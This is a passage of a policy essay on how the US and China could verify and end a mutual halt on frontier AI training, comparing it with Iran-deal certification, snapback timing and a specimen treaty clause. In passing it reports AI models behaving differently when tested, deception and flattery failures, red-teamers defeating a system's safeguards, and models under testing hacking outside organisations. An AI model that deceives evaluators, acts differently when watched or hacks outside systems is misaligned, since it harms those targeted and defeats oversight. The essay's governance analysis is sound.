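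Many ideas that work on eight chips fail on thousands, so researchers still have to test them at scale, which gives inspectors a second chance to catch a new method. They could review the code for every large training run and look for methods that were unknown before the halt. They might never find the small laboratory that developed a method, but they could stop anyone from using the method in a monitored data centre. A developer with a large secret data centre would escape this check too, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

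Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which already exist, the most promising ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare themselves, Scher prefers software that reads their code, monitors what their AI systems are working on, and refers only suspicious cases to a person. Inspectors could also work inside the companies full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978.

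Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, which is few enough to interview and watch. But these people matter less as AI systems take over the research. A company can run more copies of such a system on more chips, and the copies would be much harder to detect than a human team. Once these systems exist, a secret project needs only computing power. Scher would therefore like governments to prevent the development of such systems, but AI companies are already using AI for a growing share of their research.

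An inspector could confirm that a company had submitted its code for review. Confirming that nobody had done forbidden research for a year would require an overall judgement, like the IAEA's Broader Conclusion, but based on fewer physical traces. Scher remains uncertain how easy it would be to verify limits on research.

### What a low score means

Some conditions depend on what a model can do. An evaluation gives the model a set of tasks and records how many it completes. If it completes a difficult task without cheating or having seen the answer, it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, and someone else may later get it to succeed. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

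A halt would usually depend on a low score, because a government would want to know that a new model cannot help to build a biological weapon or run a research programme alone. According to Scher, nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Inspectors could learn from an unexpectedly high score that someone had broken the rules, but they could not clear a developer on the basis of a low one.

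Evaluators are running out of tasks that are clearly beyond the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November on tests by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

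To measure a model's time horizon, evaluators need people to do the same tasks. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A government could afford that, but it would have to pay again whenever models became too capable for the tasks to measure.

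The results are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the rate of improvement hardly changed under different assumptions, but the horizons were less certain. If METR's estimates of how long people take were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 20 hours could then be from about 9 to 46 hours. If a treaty allowed training up to a 20-hour horizon, the two governments could reasonably disagree about whether a model had passed the limit.

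The choice of measure can matter even more. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared how well 20 models and human experts design experiments and interpret the results on eight research tasks. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with less than half the computing power. The leading models' advantage in such savings has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while performance measured by the models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Whoever picks the measure for a capability trigger might therefore unintentionally decide how soon it goes off.

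Sherburn set each research problem in advance and could score the answers. Testing whether a model can choose a good problem is harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included more open-ended work, such as designing new evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. People have to grade much of this work, so a certificate based on it would depend partly on who graded it.

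### Whether the safety methods are good enough

Most plans for ending a halt require someone to conclude that developers can make stronger AI safely. That conclusion usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and a regulator decides whether to accept it.

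Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times as much computing power as the halt allows. In its safety case, the developer might argue that the new model will lack certain dangerous abilities, that monitoring will catch harmful behaviour if the model does have them, and that nobody can steal the model. It would support each claim with evidence, such as test scores and the results of hired experts' attempts to defeat the monitoring. It would also have to state its assumptions and say what would make it stop training.

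An inspector could confirm that the experts had made those attempts and that the monitoring was running, but not, in the same way, that the evidence was strong enough. A regulator judging an oil platform can compare it with many others, including some that caught fire. By contrast, the developer has to argue about a model that nobody has built yet, and much of the evidence would come from weaker models.

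Some of the evidence might come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. One condition Finke suggests is that researchers can fully explain a model's outputs. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team was turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Its tools for translating a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A safety case could use them as supporting evidence, but hardly as its main argument.

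Experts would have to judge the whole case, and they might not agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied a related kind of judgement. An AI model wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly about which was better. They estimated that other human researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time. The best AI model agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

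Choosing between research proposals is different from deciding whether a model is safe, so these figures do not predict how experts would vote on a safety case. Still, 77% is modest for pairs the study selected because people agreed on them. Two competent panels, one in Washington and one in Beijing, could easily reach different conclusions from the same file. The result for AI models also counts against having an AI settle the matter.

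Optimists can reply that nobody has to certify overall safety, because inspectors could certify narrower claims much sooner. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is good evidence for this view. It covers ten known failures that already have public tests, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. AI agents developed training methods to reduce these failures in a small model, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held up on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

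A treaty could turn such results into conditions, for example by raising the cap one step once a model's rate of deception stayed below an agreed level on tests the developer had never seen. The certifier would have to keep its tests secret and replace them often, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. An inspector could answer yes or no on whether the condition was met, as the IAEA did for the items in Annex V.

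Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they are measurable. They contrast them with problems where people could misjudge an AI researcher's work and miss its errors. A developer could pass all ten tests without having solved those problems. Narrow certificates could support a small increase in the cap, but they would be weak grounds for ending a halt that governments imposed out of fear of losing control.

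### Who could sign

The IAEA's record suggests that it matters who pays a certifier, who grants it access and who can change its report. A body certifying the end of an AI halt would need sufficient access and acceptance by both sides, and no existing body has both.

| Candidate | Access | Funding | Acceptable to Washington and Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institutes | Through their own governments; probably little abroad | Their own governments | Each would probably trust only its own |
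| Independent evaluators | Whatever each developer agrees to | Varies; METR accepts donations | More plausible in Washington than in Beijing |
| Auditors hired by companies | Whatever the company grants | Presumably the company under audit | Washington supports them at home; Beijing has little reason to rely on them |
| New treaty body | Rights set out in the treaty | Member governments | Yes, if both sign |

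The American national institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly. The money could make CAISI a capable evaluator, but China is very unlikely to let an American agency decide when Chinese companies may train again. Experts from the two countries could instead inspect together and sign a joint report, but either side could then block the end of the halt by refusing to sign. IFP suggests that the two governments start more modestly, by using their AI dialogue to prepare verification methods.

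METR is independent of the companies it evaluates but depends on them for access. Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested it under an unpaid agreement. METR could use the model remotely for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR evaluated how much the model might speed up AI research. It did not check whether Anthropic was complying with the thresholds in its own policies or whether the model had particular alignment properties, which are closer to what an inspector would need to know to certify that the conditions for ending a halt had been met.

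METR also relies partly on what developers tell it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results of its GPT-5 evaluation were not misleading. Relying on such answers is reasonable for voluntary evaluations, but a rival government would want to check them.

METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers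 knew that something was missing. Readers of the Iran deal were not told this when the Joint Commission agreed its exemptions.

Anthropic's concern is legitimate, and it would be greater if the reader were a Chinese official. Under the Iran deal, any government could compare the IAEA's centrifuge counts with the limit. But the best evidence about an AI model may be unsafe for its developer to show a competitor. Governments on the other side would then have to trust the certifier more than they had to trust the IAEA on centrifuge numbers.

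The newest candidates for inspectors are auditors hired by the AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor is in a weak position to deliver bad news to a client that can choose another firm next year. But the audits could train people in work that hardly anyone does now, and some of them might later inspect for a government or a treaty body.

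A treaty body would have the strongest legal position, because both governments would have consented to its inspections in advance. Its inspection rights may still go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal, but Scher points out that no government has ever asked for one. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would also keep gathering their own evidence alongside the common inspectors. This would make cheating harder, but it would also give each government grounds to dispute the body's report.

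The new body would also need staff. Its first inspectors would probably come from the national institutes, the independent evaluators and the AI companies, most of them American or Chinese. When Iran refused inspectors of some nationalities, the IAEA could send others. If the United States and China objected to each other's experts, the new body would have few people left to send.

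## Would certification work for AI? The argument premise by premise

The Iran deal contained two sets of restrictions, and only one ended through certification by inspectors. The IAEA's report triggered the lifting of the main sanctions in January 2016. Most of the limits on Iran's nuclear programme were to end on fixed dates, whatever inspectors found.

An AI halt that binds every party has more in common with those limits than with the sanctions. Sanctions mainly restrict someone other than the government imposing them, while in a mutual halt each government restricts its own companies and gains when the ceiling rises. The exemptions that the Joint Commission allegedly granted before Implementation Day suggest how lenient governments can be when they all want a certificate, and they might want one even more under an AI halt.

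American controls on chip exports to China are the nearest AI counterpart to the sanctions, because they restrict only one side. The United States could promise to relax them based on an inspector's report, with little change to the Iran design. But China is unlikely to accept a halt on one-sided terms. The Center for American Progress quotes a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers read as China's conditions for the September 2026 talks. The post said the United States must first prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies".

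A certificate that ended a mutual halt would therefore lift the kind of restriction that the Iran deal ended on set dates, so the events of January 2016 are only indirect evidence that this would work.

Two governments can legally copy the design into a new treaty, because that treaty would rest on their own consent. In paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council repeated the deal's own statement that it sets no precedent, but this only prevents another country from claiming Iran's terms as a right.

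The case for certification has six premises:

1. Governments can write the conditions for a restart in advance.
2. Meeting those conditions makes a restart safe enough.
3. A verifier that all parties accept can get the access it needs.
4. The verifier's report takes effect without a new vote.
5. The parties stay bound by the agreement afterwards.
6. Governments can restore the halt in time if the conditions stop holding.

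### Writing the right conditions

Iran's negotiators wrote eleven items that inspectors could check, and AI developers have begun to discuss something similar. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers each adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's own loss figures. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

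One difficulty is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss while this training made its model much more capable. Negotiators in 2015 could describe a centrifuge hall in precise terms because engineers had worked with centrifuges for decades, but a list of AI conditions could be out of date before anyone had met it.

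Governments can reduce this problem by writing conditions for one small increase at a time. They could start from the conditions that AI companies already require a model to meet before release. Finke asks the companies to develop these necessary conditions into sufficient ones. Finke also proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks matter and how to address them. The survey would probably find many contradictions, but it might also find some unexpected agreement. On this basis, a list of conditions for one modest increase seems feasible, though nobody is close to writing one for removing every limit.

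Even a well-written condition can give false assurance. Finke describes a trial by Zou and colleagues in 2025, in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content. They often succeeded on single test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. The system then went into an open challenge, and within five days several people had found methods that worked on all ten. If a treaty had required that no tester succeed on all ten, the system would have passed and then failed within a week.

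A test can also make an AI agent look less able than it is, according to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. The agent needs more text to work through a longer task, so an evaluator who sets a fixed limit on text cuts it off on the longest tasks first.

A treaty could improve the tests by requiring an open challenge as well as a private one, and larger budgets for longer tasks. The size of each step up in capability matters more than the tests, because a mistaken certificate does less harm if it permits only a slightly stronger model. A small step is safer, though, only if governments can stop after taking it. Deciding whether a model is "safe enough" also means comparing its risks with those of a long halt, which include secret programmes.

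### The verifier and its report

The best evidence that inspectors could get access comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three families of agreements and found that the strongest inspection system in each had no known major failure. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons, which is surely more sensitive than the location of a data centre. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed.

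A lot depends on that preparation. Someone has to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Baker also proposes that governments start with a limited inspection system and extend it later, as they did when they expanded nuclear inspections from research reactors to every nuclear facility in a country. Some companies are already becoming a little more open to outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to bring evaluators from several outside organisations into the company and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

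Inspectors who are given access may still not produce a finding that others can use. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders could not check it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that neither its staff nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors in. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements, recounts that in 2001 the United States rejected an inspection scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect confidential business information. The Soviet Union had earlier employed more than 50,000 people in a secret weapons programme while it belonged to that convention.

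A certificate could instead rely on facts that inspectors can confirm without learning how a company builds its models. Inspectors can count chips, watch a company shut down a training run, or give a model a secret test and record the score. This would make access easier to negotiate, but the certificate would leave out some of the most useful evidence.

A good reason to let the verifier's report take effect automatically is that, if each increase needed a new vote, a government that has fallen behind in AI could delay everyone else. France held up Libya's sanctions relief in 2003 to get more money for victims' families, and an AI power could have far more to gain from delay.

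Legislators would ask why an international official should decide when American companies may train more powerful systems. The US government could also bypass the certificate by using powers such as export controls against a company that was complying with the treaty. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress.

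Governments would still make the main decision when they adopted the list. They could also prepare their domestic rules in advance, as the European Union and the United States did for Iran in October 2015. The report would raise only the treaty's ceiling, and any government could keep a lower one at home. If the United States kept a lower ceiling, China's companies could still go ahead, so the US government would have a strong reason to let its own companies follow.

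### Staying in the agreement

Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, was sceptical of the 2015 deal from the start and doubted that the United States would honour it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The American withdrawal in 2018 confirmed his doubt, and Chinese leaders have good reason to remember it. The risk extends beyond the United States and Iran. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. It mainly blamed Western support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with whether the treaty's limits were working. Both countries said they would keep to those limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other did.

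Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not solve the problem, because a party can sometimes leave anyway. Finke quotes the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows this if, for instance, circumstances that were essential to the party's consent have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks one likely case for AI is an outside country that gets a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

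A mutual halt has one advantage over the Iran deal. When the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, it gave up little at first because Iran kept to the main limits for another year. If it left an AI halt, it would free China's companies as well as its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the American industry stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a lead that narrow, both governments have something to lose from a renewed race.

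This threat would not keep a government in the agreement if it was sure of winning the race or believed its rival was already cheating. Each party's willingness to stay therefore depends partly on how quickly it could respond to a breach.

### Restoring a halt after models exist

When a government restores sanctions, trade that had been legal immediately becomes illegal. Restoring an AI halt would stop further training, but it would not undo what developers had already done. A trained model is a file that people can copy, and researchers would still know any better training methods they had found. The Iran deal had a milder form of this problem, because restoring its limits could not erase what Iran's engineers had learned from advanced centrifuges.

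The effect of a restored halt would depend on where the new models were. Inspectors could watch a developer shut down a model it kept on its own servers, but if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody could collect all the copies. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Governments that took a year to notice a problem might well find that a similar ability was already free to download.

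The length of the snapback procedure is a second difficulty. Once a government gave notice, the sanctions on Iran stayed lifted for another 30 days. Suppose that an AI agreement copied this, and that a developer with 100,000 chips trained as much as it could before the ceiling fell:

- One chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, it does 4 × 10¹⁴.
- Together, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
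- There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so the total is about 10²⁶ operations.

That is a hundred times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It is also about a fifth of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ used in the largest training run known by mid-2026 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

The calculation also assumes a data centre that is small by current standards. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and of 760,000 in May 2026. At the same 40% utilisation, the 2026 data centre could do 10²⁶ operations in four days and match the largest known training run in 19 days.

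A thirty-day procedure suited uranium much better than it would suit AI. While Iran kept to the deal's limits, it would have needed about twelve months to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, so the procedure left about eleven months to respond. A month is long enough to train a leading AI model.

An AI agreement should therefore reverse the order, so that training above the old ceiling stops as soon as a government gives notice, and the parties argue afterwards. A false alarm would then interrupt training for some days or weeks. The government that raised it would have to stop too, which would discourage misuse somewhat but do little to restrain a government that was behind and liked the halt.

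A quick stop also requires governments to know where the chips are. The Iran deal is a useful model because its monitoring was meant to outlast its limits. The main limits on enrichment were to end after 15 years, but inspectors would monitor centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25. Inspectors should likewise keep tracking AI chips long after the ceiling has risen.

Governments could probably reverse a small step for a limited time if they could stop development quickly, kept monitoring it, and banned publication of the new models. Once the weights and methods were public, governments could no longer reverse that step and could only prevent the next one.

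### Gan's shrinking response window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to study how long a government would have to respond if another party cheated. Gan concludes that this time gets shorter the longer a halt lasts, even if neither country makes any visible progress.

Gan's example has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months, but they keep doing safety research and adding chips. The argument then runs as follows:

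1. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because it begins by learning mostly from the leader, and has less left to learn as the gap closes.
2. Computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower starts after a year, and 5.7 months after two years.
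3. Inspectors may or may not discover the cheating before then. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.
4. With less time to discover a cheat, inspectors need to monitor more intensively, and that costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from complying rather than racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it will pay no more than that for monitoring.
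5. At the assumed cost of monitoring, this money buys enough only while catching up takes at least 6.89 months. That stops being true after 18.9 months.

After that date, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the halt. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would choose to comply |
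|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and both verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |

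The example's range ends at 31.8 months. Beyond that, the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the leader's own cheating would always take 12 months to bring it any benefit, and that the two governments never renegotiate. Overtaking the frozen leader counts as a decisive success for the follower, even though in the same model the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the highest level of AI first.

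The assumption about chips may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, not six, and companies might buy fewer during a halt. Since the growing stock of chips shortens the response time, an agreement that also limited new chips could last considerably longer.

The example may be too optimistic in another respect. The penalty for cheating is that the other country restarts its own programme. If a race is very likely to end in catastrophe, a government might prefer to keep waiting even after catching the cheat, and the cheat could count on that. In Gan's scenario where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4.

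Even in the successful cases, monitoring deters cheating but does not prevent it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time.

Gan's general point, that every week a procedure takes leaves one week less to respond, is more useful than any of the dates. A week also matters more late in a halt than at the start. A 30-day countdown before a government could respond would have much the same effect as the one-month delay in the table, which shortens cooperation by about four months.

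### A specimen clause

Suppose that the United States and China have adopted Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, with approval required above 10²², and a treaty body acts as the verifier. They now want to raise the ceiling one step, to 10²⁵. This would again allow runs of the size behind DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two published models that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, although better methods would produce more capable models at the same scale. The clause might read:

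1. The ceiling rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations seven days after the Verifier reports that all of these items are met:
   - Inspectors have visited every declared site with more than 16 advanced chips in the past 90 days.
   - They have found no unapproved training run above 10²² operations in the past year.
   - Models trained under the old ceiling stay below the agreed failure rates on tests that their developers have never seen.
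   - In a drill, each party has stopped all its large training runs within 24 hours.
2. The Verifier reports each item as "met", "not met" or "cannot tell".
3. For one year after the increase, developers keep any model trained above the old ceiling inside monitored sites, and publish neither the model nor the methods behind it.
4. Any party, or the Verifier, may suspend the increase by sending the Verifier's Director-General a notice with reasons. All training above the old ceiling stops within 24 hours.
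5. The suspension ends after 60 days unless the Verifier has reported an item as "not met" or "cannot tell".
6. A party loses its right to suspend on the day it announces that it is leaving. The other parties may then leave at once.

The drill is included because an untested promise to stop quickly is worth little. The 24-hour limit has to be short because 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in under three days.

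### Four events from the Iran record

*A party leaves, as the United States did in 2018.* The clause could not prevent this. It would settle the question that arose in 2020, whether a government that had left could still trigger the return of sanctions, because a party that had left could no longer suspend the increase. The right to leave at once would also protect the remaining party better than Iran's right to reduce its compliance protected Iran, since the remaining party's companies could start training the same day. But that party might still depend on the other country for chips, and a new race would begin.

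*The verifier loses access, as the IAEA did in Iran.* Before the increase, a finding of "cannot tell" would keep the ceiling where it was. After the increase, a government could suspend it until inspectors got back in. This is cautious, but it rewards a government that keeps inspectors out because it wants the halt to continue. The parties could add a deadline, so that if a government refused entry for 60 days without good reason, the others could leave at once. Raising the ceiling only for the country that had let inspectors in would punish the right party, but it would make the halt one-sided, and the excluded government would probably abandon it.

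*Someone contests a notice, as happened in 2020 and 2025.* The Iran dispute continued to do harm long after the vote. According to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*, Iran's top priority in the June 2026 talks was to end all UN and IAEA resolutions against it. Negotiators therefore faced the old argument about whether the UN sanctions had come back. Under the clause, one named official would receive the notice, and the chips would stop while the parties argued. A government that called the notice invalid could keep training, but inspectors would see it doing so.

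The greater danger is abuse of the clause. A government that was behind could block the increase permanently by sending a new notice every 60 days. The clause would need another sentence limiting each party to perhaps one notice a year unless the Verifier supported more.

*The list can be met while the danger remains, as critics said of Iran's list in 2016.* In July 2026, AI models under internal testing hacked outside organisations. If this happened a week after the ceiling rose, every item could still be "met", because hacking is not on the list. Either government could stop training for 60 days, but then the ceiling would rise again unless both agreed to add a new item. Sixty days might be enough to fix a known fault, but hardly enough if nobody understood why the models had done it.

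Letting the Verifier extend a suspension for any serious danger would close this gap, but it would give an international official the open-ended discretion that the list was meant to avoid. The two governments would have to decide which risk worried them more.

### Certificate, vote or date

The clause makes the certificate sufficient. Governments could instead require a certificate and then a vote, or let the halt expire on a set date unless they renewed it. The four events would play out differently:

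| Event | Certificate is enough | Certificate plus a vote | Expiry unless renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party leaves | The others may leave at once | The same, if the treaty allows it | An unhappy party may simply wait for the date |
| The verifier loses access | The ceiling stays or comes back down | The ceiling stays; no vote takes place | The halt ends on the date unless all agree to renew |
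| Someone contests a notice | Training stops during the dispute | Fewer disputes, since doubters can vote no first | The dispute matters only until the date |
| The list is met but danger remains | The ceiling rises, and governments must react | Either government can block the increase | The halt ends if either refuses to renew |

A vote gives the best protection against an incomplete list, because governments can consider whatever the inspectors left out. But a vote also lets one government prolong the halt for commercial reasons. Iraq's experience in the 1990s suggests that a party also has less reason to meet the conditions if it doubts it will ever win the vote.

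A date is the easiest of the three to verify and perhaps the easiest to agree on, but it ends the halt whether or not anyone has reduced the danger. Finke adds that companies can concentrate their lobbying around an expiry date. Governments may also leave renewal very late, as they did with New START, whose five-year extension took effect in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. But Gan's model suggests that a long halt may become impossible to police, and a short term would make governments review their monitoring before then.

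The choice between a certificate and a vote should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A certificate could be enough for a small first increase in the ceiling, because governments could still stop and the new models would remain in monitored sites. A vote makes more sense for a large increase, or for permission to publish the new models' weights, because neither government could undo the result. If the two governments would sign only a halt with an end date, they could accept the end date and use certificates to raise the ceiling before then.
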